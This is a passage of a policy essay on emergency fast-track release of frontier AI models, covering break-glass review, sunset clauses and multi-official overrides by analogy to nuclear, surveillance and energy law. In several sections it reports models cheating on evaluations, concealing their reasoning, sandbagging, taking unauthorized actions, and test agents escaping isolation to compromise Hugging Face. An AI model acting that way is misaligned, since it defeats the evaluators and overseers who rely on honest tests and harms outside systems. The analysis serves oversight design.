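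But money doesn't guarantee access to the models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and the previous Mythos model took 17 of those actions. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but a reviewer that depends on voluntary access can lose it at any time, including during an emergency.

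### From emergency plans to working parts

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for this kind of readiness. It recommended a federal AI emergency unit, written plans with triggers for specific scenarios, regular drills, a hotline with trained staff, and auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It focused mostly on detecting and containing dangerous AI, but the same people and plans could also support an expedited review.

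The government has since built some of these parts, including standing agreements with the main developers and an interagency group of testers. The executive order of June 2026 added a classified benchmark for hacking skills. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 and published a playbook for sharing information in January 2025. Neither exercise included practice in deciding whether to release a model. There is no public sign of resident inspectors or of a standing emergency unit like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed.

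IFP reports that in the spring of 2026, the White House hurriedly set up a task force after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, and that CISA, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks later. Agreements that covered CISA as well as CAISI would have prevented this delay.

Test suites are easier to prepare in advance. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for the chemistry risks of AI models and the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). IFP expects such suites to last many years before they need major updates, so engineers could build them early and then switch to running them. That estimate looks optimistic for hacking tests, given how quickly models improve.

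Extra staff are harder to find at short notice, because security clearances can take months. IFP mentions temporary assignments from other agencies and outside institutions, but considers them a stopgap. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to serve as assessors. These centers already have defense contracts, technical staff and secure facilities, but the federation accepts that bringing in another assessor takes time. Reserve assessors would have to practice with the actual tests every year, or they would spend the first days of an emergency learning the software.

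### What a few days of testing can find

Outside testers already work on near-emergency timetables. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the British institute had three working days and CAISI had a week. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, decided it could not develop the necessary experiments in time and gave no formal assessment. SecureBio had eight days for its biology tests of GPT-5.5 in April. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

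The list omits the many models with no disclosed testing period, and its author compiled it with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it. If it is roughly right, a five-day emergency review would be no shorter than some ordinary ones. There would be little left to cut, and lengthening the normal review might be the more useful reform.

Longer reviews would not solve every problem, because a result can also depend on how the tests are scored. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often found shortcuts, such as looking up hidden test cases. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if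 the shortcuts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. An official who wanted to release the model could quote the lower figure, and an opponent could quote the higher one. The rules for scoring shortcuts should therefore be settled in advance, along with the tests.

METR's case was not unusual. In July 2026, AISI, the British institute, reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Models can also tell that they are being tested. Callahan, in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, reports that Apollo Research, METR and AISI all found evidence that GPT-5.6 reasons about its behavior during safety evaluations and conceals it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which testers call sandbagging.

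These problems affect a five-day review more than a 30-day one. Testers who suspect sandbagging can retrain the model on similar tasks or disguise the test as ordinary work and compare the results, but this takes time. A short review is therefore more trustworthy when it finds a danger than when it finds none. If a model breaks into a practice network on the second day, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they may have used the wrong tools or the model may have been sandbagging.

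### Could readiness weaken the gate?

A well-staffed fast route is tempting to use when there is no emergency. Once a reviewer has cleared one model in five days, developers will ask why theirs need 30, and officials who judge the office by its speed will find that awkward to answer. The FDA's voucher pilot far outgrew its planned size without any emergency. Close contact with developers adds to this risk, because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked at frontier companies and may return to them. Khan recommends recusal rules and waiting periods for that reason.

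Lawmakers could limit this by reserving the five-day route for declared emergencies and requiring the full review to continue after any fast approval. A count of refusals and conditions would also help outsiders see whether the fast reviews ever stopped anything. Some drift toward routine use would probably happen anyway, but that seems less dangerous than an office that can't finish its reviews, because even a routine test can catch a serious defect.

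Other dangers take time to appear however many testers there are. Doubling the staff lets an office run twice as many tests in a week, but those tests can't show how people will use a model after six months or what attackers will discover once thousands of them have tried. The International AI Safety Report concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. Drug regulators face the same limit with rare side effects, so they keep monitoring drugs after approval. An AI reviewer could similarly widen access in steps, with enough time at each step for slow problems to show up. During an emergency, that means giving the model to the hospitals that need it while everyone else waits.

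## Acting first and being reviewed afterwards

Some emergencies leave no time for a review beforehand, even if a reviewer is ready to start. If the intruders in the hospital example are switching off ventilators this afternoon, a five-day test would come too late, just as a 30-day one would. Lawmakers can provide a break-glass procedure for such cases, which lets someone act at once but requires a record and a later review. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can break but which show that they have been used.

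Hospitals use the procedure for patient records. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* explains that a clinician can override the normal access controls in a true emergency but must give a reason, the software logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards. In Rhode Island, according to RIQI's *Temporary Emergency Access*, staff must attest that there is an emergency, their access may not continue after it ends, and patients can ask for a list of disclosures.

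For an AI model, a complete procedure would have five steps:

1. The law states a trigger, such as an attack that is disabling life-support equipment.
2. A named official decides to release the model and signs the decision.
3. The developer's servers automatically record who uses the model and for what.
4. An outside reviewer examines the decision and the model within, say, 72 hours.
5. If the reviewer finds the release unjustified, access ends and whoever misused the procedure pays a penalty.

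Without steps 4 and 5, this would just be a waiver with good records.

### Pilots, reactor operators and wiretaps

The US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command the final authority on operating the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report only if the agency asks for one. This review is loose, but controllers can usually see when an airliner leaves its assigned altitude, and the pilot has a strong reason to avoid foolish risks because he or she is also on board.

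US nuclear regulators wrote a stricter rule after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident made it necessary to shut off tanks that could have pushed nitrogen into the reactor core, but the plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating limits in its license, prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need during licensing. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) proposed solution. The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its license when public safety immediately requires it and no adequate action within the license is apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The plant must also notify the NRC, currently within an hour.

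The commissioners chose not to require the NRC's own consent. They thought requiring it would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and that NRC staff on site might not be qualified to give it. They expected plants to use the rule rarely, planned to review each use carefully, and intended to take enforcement action only if a plant had acted unreasonably in the circumstances.

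Under draft guidance in NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes from the senior operator to more senior staff if they are available. Those staff need neither an operator's license nor a licensed operator's agreement, so an executive could decide without the person who knows the reactor best.

The NRC can also agree not to enforce a requirement when a temporary breach would force a shutdown that does nothing for safety, as NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes. This probably helps to keep the emergency rule for emergencies, because a plant with a merely inconvenient limit can ask the NRC for discretion instead.

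The emergency rule also appears in the NRC's newer reactor regulations, in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*. A separate eCFR provision covers departures from limits during a national security emergency established by Congress or the president. An operator who breaks a limit to cool the core is acting to protect the public, which is also the purpose of the limit. Under the national security provision, a plant may have to give up some safety for another goal, which is closer to releasing an untested model during a war.

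The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has the strictest review of the three. Normally the government needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency the Attorney General can authorize the wiretap without an order, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for one within seven days. If the judge refuses, the wiretap ends and the government can't use what it heard as evidence, with a narrow exception for threats of death or serious injury.

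Congress set the deadline at 24 hours when it passed the act in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008, so officials can now act without a judge's approval for seven times as long. The bar on evidence also restrains a prosecutor more than an intelligence officer, who may only want to know where a suspect is going next week. These rules could not restrain officials who avoided the court altogether, as they did in a secret surveillance program after 2001.

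### When the exception becomes routine

Emergency access in a hospital can become routine without anyone deciding that it should. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records, where staff could exceed their normal permissions when they judged that a patient's treatment required it. The researchers found this use too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. According to a conference report by Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, it made up about 25% of all accesses and was concentrated in certain wards.

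*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for what is probably the same study. About 45% of users had authorized themselves to open records, and staff had opened about half of 100,000 patients' records this way. Both sets of figures can be right, because staff open the same record many times.

Most of this access was probably innocent. Its concentration in certain wards suggests that the normal permissions didn't match how people there worked, perhaps because patients moved between departments faster than the software could follow. But heavy use makes review impractical even when each use is innocent. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on one access to each of those 50,000 records, the review would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. Reviewers would find it very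 hard to spot a nurse who did look up a neighbor.

Quick follow-up can help when someone detects misuse. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial at an American medical center whose monitoring system had flagged 444 employees for opening records without permission. About half received an email the same night telling them the hospital had noticed, and they were far less likely than the others to do it again. The flagged employees had no right to open the records, so a warning might have less effect on people who think they are using an emergency power correctly.

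### The FBI's exigent letters

The FBI case is worse because the bureau promised a follow-up and then mostly failed to provide it. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Fine, 2010) describes how the FBI obtained telephone records after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Agents normally needed a subpoena or a national security letter, a written demand that a senior official must sign. Phone companies could also hand over records voluntarily in a genuine emergency. The FBI instead began using "exigent letters" that cited urgent circumstances and stated that subpoenas were already on their way.

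One headquarters unit sent at least 722 of these letters from March 2003 to November 2006, about 16 a month, requesting records on more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Many of the letters involved no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena. No supervisor or lawyer had to approve them. When the inspectors asked why employees had signed statements they knew were false, some said they had inherited the practice, and others thought someone else had checked.

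The phone companies had their own staff in the unit's office, which made requests easy. Those staff sometimes drafted the letters for FBI employees to sign. Agents also asked for records by email, in person and on sticky notes, covering at least 3,500 numbers, and sometimes just looked at the companies' screens. A senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". The FBI kept such poor records that Fine's office could not establish how many informal requests there had been.

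FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and did not stop them. In 2006, after the inspectors started asking questions, the bureau issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover earlier requests, although the law does not allow retroactive ones. The FBI ended the practice after Fine's office published its first report on national security letters in March 2007. It later deleted records relating to nearly 20% of the numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

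Some of the letters helped agents assess very serious terrorist threats, and Fine acknowledges the pressure they were under. But a lawful emergency route was available, and using it properly would have been slower mainly because someone would have had to write down a reason. The case also shows that a promise of later review is a weak safeguard when only the person responsible for the paperwork knows it is missing. Under FISA, by contrast, a judge hears about the wiretap on the day it starts and can notice if no application follows.

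### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already includes an emergency procedure. The Act normally requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in policing or critical infrastructure, to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market, but Article 46 allows two exceptions.

Under the slower procedure, a national market surveillance authority can permit a specific system before its assessment is finished. The authority needs a justified request and exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. The permission applies only in that country and for a limited period while the assessment continues. According to the article's recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, quick access to new technology may be crucial for health and safety.

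The authority may still give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the act's substantive requirements, which include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Without a finished assessment, it would need to do some quick checking of its own. For most of the high-risk uses that the act lists, providers normally carry out the assessment themselves, so a careful authority might examine an emergency system more closely than any outsider examines a system that goes through the normal process.

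The authority must then inform the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified. If somebody does, the Commission consults those involved and can have the permission withdrawn. Article 46 does not suspend the permission in the meantime or set a deadline for the Commission's decision.

The faster exception is the true break-glass procedure. In an urgent situation, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission "during or after the use without undue delay". If the request is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

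"Undue delay" is a weak deadline. The same act sets a firm one for live facial recognition in public places, giving police 24 hours after an urgent use to request authorization. Article 46 also has no mechanism for discovering that police never made a request, which was the FBI's problem. Discarding results is only a partial remedy. Deleting a list of suspects doesn't undo the arrests police made with it, and the FBI needed years to find and delete records that it had copied into its databases.

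For most police systems, the act requires countries to give the supervisory role to an outside reviewer, either a data protection authority or a body with similar independence. But the information shared with other countries excludes sensitive operational data from law enforcement, so foreign authorities may have little information on which to base an objection.

There is no record of how well any of this works. Article 46 takes effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments the EU agreed this year postpone the main high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those requirements apply, there is little for the article to make an exception from. The article applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover the release of a general-purpose model as such. The act also excludes systems used only for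 military or national security purposes.

### Which AI releases can be undone

Later review can prevent only harm that has not happened yet. A developer can end access to a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did in June. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). But an attacker who has already used a hosted model to write a working exploit keeps the exploit. Hospitals that have relied on the model for three days will also fight to keep it, so access should end automatically unless the reviewer confirms the release.

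A developer that publishes the weights also has no log of what people do with their copies. A reviewer could still punish the developer or warn possible victims, but could not undo the release.

Internal use is harder to classify because the developer can switch its own model off, but the model may already have done the damage. Perez describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI examined its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut it down but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI needed another four days to work out that its own agents were responsible, so a review with a 72-hour deadline could have ended before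 then. Someone needs to check the containment before tests like this one, even if the rest of the review comes later.

Someone must also have the power and the technical means to stop a system. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on how the two models classified the incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. Of 40 AI governance instruments in the survey, only seven had binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained when a stopped system may resume.

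### When later review is a real check

The earlier inequality can be extended to this choice. Let *r* be the share of the loss that a reviewer can still prevent by ending access after the release, and *f* the chance that the review takes place and someone acts on it. With the same *p*, *s*, *L*, *h* and *d* as before, acting first beats waiting for the review when

*f · r · p · s · L > p · s · L − h · d*

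The left side is the loss that a later review prevents. The right side is the net gain of reviewing first, assuming that the review always happens and counts. In the earlier illustration, a five-day review prevented an average loss of 6,000 and each day of waiting caused a loss of 1,000, so the net gain was 1,000. The table compares this with acting first, using invented values for *r*.

| What happens before the review | Share of loss still preventable (*r*) | Net gain if the review always happens | Net gain if it happens one time in ten |
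|---|---|---|---|
| A few response teams get hosted access | 90% | 5,400 | 540 |
| The public gets hosted access | 60% | 3,600 | 360 |
| The developer runs agents internally | 30% | 1,800 | 180 |
| The developer publishes the weights | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With a dependable review, acting first beats waiting in every row except the last, where it is no better than a waiver. If reviewers follow up only one time in ten, waiting is better in every row. The two options break even when *f* times *r* equals one in six. If waiting cost only 200 a day, the break-even point would rise to five in six, which few releases could reach. Acting first therefore makes sense when delay is very costly and someone can still undo most of the harm.

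Reversibility depends on the form of the release, so lawmakers can secure it by restricting the procedure to hosted access for named users. A real review is harder to secure. It becomes less likely as the procedure is used more, because the reviewers run out of time, as they would have in the Norwegian hospital. A law could limit the number of emergency releases per year and require the agency to revise its ordinary review once it reaches the limit. Frequent exceptions are often a sign that the normal rule is too slow or fits badly, which more auditing won't fix.

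The record must not depend on the official who uses the power. This is fairly easy with a hosted model, because the server can log each request and notify the reviewer as soon as emergency access begins. The reviewer then knows a review is due even if the official never files anything. The logs should go to a system that neither the official nor the developer can edit.

The reviewer should also work outside the organization that acted. The FBI's own lawyers gave advice that kept the exigent letters in use, while an inspector general from the wider Justice Department got them stopped. Distance also helps because it's awkward to report a colleague at the next desk.

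A fine deters false emergency claims only if its average cost to the developer is larger than the gain. If an early release is worth $10 million to a developer and reviewers catch one false claim in four, a $20 million fine costs the developer $5 million on average, so a false claim is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $40 million. An official may care more about losing the power to authorize further releases than about money.

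But a penalty that falls on every mistake would bring back the problem from Three Mile Island, where following the license could be dangerous. The NRC does better by judging whether the action was reasonable given what the operators faced, even if it later disagrees with their choice. An official who released a model to save patients and turned out to be wrong should lose the access but keep the job. An official who invented the emergency or hid the log should lose the job as well.

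## Time limits and sunset clauses

An official may be right to release a model to save patients but have no good reason to keep it running three months later. By then the hospitals have rebuilt their networks, but their staff are used to the model and nobody wants to switch it off. A time limit settles in advance when the release ends. Lawmakers have often put time limits on emergency powers, with mixed results, and a limit on the wrong thing can do harm.

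### Three different end dates

In the hospital example, a law could set an end date for the emergency, for one model's permission or for the gate itself. When the emergency ends, new models go back to the 30-day test. A model released early goes offline when its permission ends, and stays offline until it passes the full review. A law needs end dates for both the emergency and the permission, or a rule that links them, because ending the emergency alone does not take a model already in use offline. Drug law links them by ending an emergency authorization when the declaration that allowed it ends.

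Unlike those two dates, which bring review back, an end date for the gate removes review for every model at once. Such a date usually comes from a sunset clause, which ends a power or law on a fixed date unless it is renewed. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems but end the program after seven years unless Congress renews it. The program has a time limit because it is partly an experiment. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent oversight system, then update the plan every year. But if Congress never acts on the plan, the testing stops. The bill would also bar developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the program, but it doesn't specify what happens to that ban after the program ends.

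A safety program can expire even when almost all House members support it. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, federal inspectors checked security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the inspectors' authority expired days later. Two years later, Congress had still not restored it. An AI release gate that came up for renewal during a war could expire the same way, because its opponents would only have to delay a vote.

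### What makes a limit effective

A time limit on an emergency power constrains officials more if someone else has to renew it, because whoever wanted the power will usually want to keep it. It also helps if each renewal requires a new finding about current facts, not just a signature. The law should end the power if nobody renews it. A cap on total length stops officials from extending the power indefinitely through short renewals.

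A short permission can outlast a longer one if it is easier to renew. A 90-day permission that officials renew nine times out of ten lasts 900 days on average, while a one-year permission that they renew half the time lasts an average of 730 days. If the gate itself expires unless Congress renews it, each renewal is another chance for it to lapse. With a 90% chance of renewal each time, the gate has a 73% chance of surviving three renewals.

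### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, has unusually detailed time limits. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.

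To extend the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons and, if the department has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment that applies them. It lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 more and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Restricting a model for a full year would therefore take a final order and three renewals. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order instead unless the facts have materially changed.

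At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define the phrase, and the department itself judges whether the evidence is adequate. The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, which can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges who apply that standard usually defer to an agency on technical questions. Suing does not suspend the order, but the court must set a schedule within ten days. The developer can also challenge each renewal as a new final order.

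Congress would receive every order within three days and a report on the use of the power every six months. The bill forbids officials from using any other power to restrict a model on this ground, and if they did, the developer could ask the court to block them.

The bill does not cap the number of renewals. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also lists no expiry date for the whole act, so its audits and reporting duties would continue until Congress repealed them.

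The FRONTIER Act is still only a bill. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign of a House vote on the FRONTIER Act.

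#### The same clause for an emergency release

Under section 8, a model goes back into use if the Secretary does nothing. That makes sense for a power to restrict models, since it keeps a company from losing its product indefinitely. A power to release a model before its review is finished should do the opposite and take the model offline if nobody acts. Most of the clause can be reversed in the same way. The periods in the last column are illustrative.

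| Part | Section 8 (restricting a model) | Turned round (releasing a model early) |
|---|---|---|
| First order | Up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination | 14 days of hosted access for named hospitals |
| Renewal | Up to 90 days, on a new finding | 30 days, on a new finding and the test results so far |
| Cap | None | Two renewals |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary, before the Secretary's own department | On the official who wants the release, before the outside reviewer |
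| Courts | No review of the first order, except on constitutional claims | The reviewer can go to court at once |
| Other federal routes | Closed | Closed |
| If nobody acts | The model returns to use | The model goes offline |

The cap would come after 74 days, which leaves ample time for a 30-day review even if half the testers are helping hospitals. The court rule needs the largest change, because barring early court review in a release clause would shield the official during the weeks when an unreviewed model could do the most damage. None of these limits would work for a model whose weights have been published.

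### The Energy Department's 90-day orders

Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run in an emergency. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last at most 90 days, but the department can renew it for up to 90 days at a time when it finds this necessary. The power is mainly for short-term situations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, the department said when it wrote its rules in 1981 that the rules were not meant to replace prudent planning by utilities.

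The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025. Its main owner had announced the early closure in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-39*. Eight days before the closing date, the department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. It has since renewed that order six times. The latest renewal, listed in the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), runs through February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after the planned closure.

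The department had also kept five plants besides Campbell available, and Utility Dive reported early in 2026 that it had let none of these orders lapse. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* lists the earlier renewals, and combining it with the department's own list gives 23 renewals at the six plants by mid-November 2026. If each decision had carried an independent 10% chance of ending the order, a run this long would happen only about 9% of the time. Requiring a new finding evidently did little to limit the orders when the department that wanted the plants open also made the finding.

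The department has a serious argument. Electricity demand is rising, and the regional grid operator projected a shortfall of 1.4 gigawatts for 2027, about the output of the Campbell plant. But a shortage forecast two years ahead is a planning problem, and nobody can say when it will stop being an emergency.

The same power works much better when the emergency has a visible end. On September 16, 2026, the grid operator PJM asked for an emergency order, and the department issued one for September 17 and 18, which ended on schedule. Other grid operators and utilities have received similar orders for a few days of strain, sometimes with one short extension. An AI law could similarly end a permission when an event that outsiders can check occurs, such as the hospitals' return to normal operation.

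#### A ruling on an expired order

Michigan and environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order, but it had expired about nine months before the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case in May 2026 (E&E News, *Judges question coal plant emergency orders*). On September 11, the court ruled that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The judges wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

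By then the department had renewed the order five times, and it did so again on November 13. The new order requires the grid operator to run the plant only in the hours necessary to meet the emergency, wording that does not appear in the department's summary of the August order. The ruling may have prompted that change, but it did not close the plant. When each order lasts 90 days and a lawsuit takes 15 months, the government can lose in court and still get most of what it wanted. The FRONTIER Act's fast schedule for courts would help, and so would a rule that applies a court's decision against one order to its renewals.

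### Britain's temporary terrorism laws

After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. The act allowed police to hold suspects without charge for up to seven days, the last five with the Home Secretary's approval, and allowed ministers to exclude people from Great Britain. It would expire after six months unless Parliament extended it.

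Parliament kept extending the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The temporary provisions lasted 26 years, until permanent powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them in February 2001. Terrorist attacks continued for most of that time, and many members who voted for renewal no doubt thought the powers were still necessary. But the procedure also made renewal easy. Members could accept or reject an extension order but not amend it, and they usually debated it only briefly.

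Real changes came with the new acts. The 1984 act, for example, limited each exclusion order to three years. The act itself could last no more than five years, however often Parliament extended it, so the government had to introduce another bill, which members could amend. The 1989 act omitted this five-year cap.

### The PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, expanded the government's surveillance powers. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new end date. In return, skeptical members got a requirement that the Justice Department's inspector general audit the FBI's national security letters, and that audit exposed the exigent letters. The power to issue national security letters was not due to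 expire, so the deadline gave members leverage over more than the expiring powers.

In 2010 and 2011 Congress extended the remaining powers three times without changing them. Few people outside the government knew that officials were using one of them, section 215, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed it in 2013. When the powers next came up for renewal, in June 2015, they lapsed for about a day, and Congress then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The 2015 deadline would probably have passed like the earlier ones if Snowden had not revealed the program, but it meant that the program's defenders could not block change just by doing nothing.

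The powers lapsed again on March 15, 2020. In May the Senate voted 80 to 16 for a renewal with stronger protections, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders gave up on a vote. The FBI went back to the narrower power over business records that it had before 2001. It could still use the lapsed powers in investigations that had begun earlier, so the lapse took effect gradually. An emergency permission for an AI model should have no such exception, or every hospital that already used the model could keep using it.

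### COVID-19 laws that expired

Many emergency powers from the pandemic ended on time. Norway's parliament gave its government special powers for one month in March 2020, extended them once and let them expire in May. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers ended in March 2022. Ministers could have asked for six more months but did so for only a few provisions.

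Scotland's own coronavirus law had a cap of 18 months. As the cap approached in June 2021, the Scottish Parliament used an emergency timetable to pass a new act that dropped some of the powers and extended the rest. Like the British cap of 1984, this one forced lawmakers to review the powers again but did not end them.

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) surveys 409 laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information from around the world. Sunset clauses and mandatory reviews were rare, except in measures that responded to COVID-19. Many of those had fixed expiry dates, and they make up a substantial share of the 34 measures no longer in force. The survey covers only one area of law and did not track how often lawmakers renewed measures. The pandemic also eased within about two years, and by then voters were tired of restrictions. These laws are therefore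 weak evidence of how expiry dates work while officials still feel threatened.

### Does renewal become routine?

| Power | Who renews it | New finding required? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department orders | The department that issued them | Yes | 23 renewals at six plants, no lapse |
| UK terrorism acts | Parliament, at the government's request | No | Extended for 26 years, then made permanent |
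| PATRIOT Act powers | Congress | No | 14 made permanent, two amended and later lapsed |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Parliament, at the government's request | No | Mostly expired after two years |

All four powers expire unless someone acts, so automatic expiry can't explain why the results differ. The skeptics are right that renewal is the usual outcome while a threat lasts. The power that the issuing department renews by itself has the most one-sided record, but four hand-picked cases can't establish that self-renewal was the cause.

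Expiry dates have led to amendments, as their defenders say, but mostly when lawmakers had to pass a new law and had learned something since the last one. To create both conditions, an AI law could require the outside reviewer to publish a report two months before the emergency power expires, covering every early release, and could allow renewal only through a bill that lawmakers can amend.

A gate also needs updating, and without a deadline Congress may leave outdated tests in place for decades. But the deadline can apply to a federal law's override of state AI laws rather than to the gate itself. A draft that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors circulated in June would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July overrides certain state laws with no time limit.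 The three-year version was better for keeping a federal gate up to date, because AI companies want protection from differing state rules and would have had a reason to ask Congress for a new law as the date approached. If Congress had done nothing, the federal review would have continued and the states could have added their own.

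## Overrides that need several officials to agree

An expiry date limits how long an exception lasts but doesn't make it harder to get. A law can make it harder by requiring several officials to agree before they set aside a gate's result. Suppose the hospital model has failed its five-day test because it entered systems that were off limits. The officials running the response still want to use it, and they may be right, since the hospitals have nothing better. An official deciding alone could be exhausted or under orders, and a vote among seven people gives some protection against both.

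US species protection law has had such an override since 1978. The Endangered Species Committee can let a federal project go ahead even if it may wipe out a species, so people call it the "God Squad". It voted on three cases in its first 47 years. Then, on March 31, 2026, it met for about 15 minutes and exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico.

### The Tellico compromise

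The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or permit anything likely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when opponents invoked this rule because the reservoir would flood the only known home of the snail darter, a small fish. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the act had no exception for a nearly finished dam.

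Some members of Congress were already trying to weaken the Endangered Species Act, and the House passed a bill that would have exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming from all federal regulation. Senators John Culver and Howard Baker proposed a committee that could grant exemptions case by case, and Congress adopted a version of it in the fall of 1978. This override may well have preserved the act's power to block projects, because the alternatives were a weaker act or separate laws exempting particular dams.

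### The normal route

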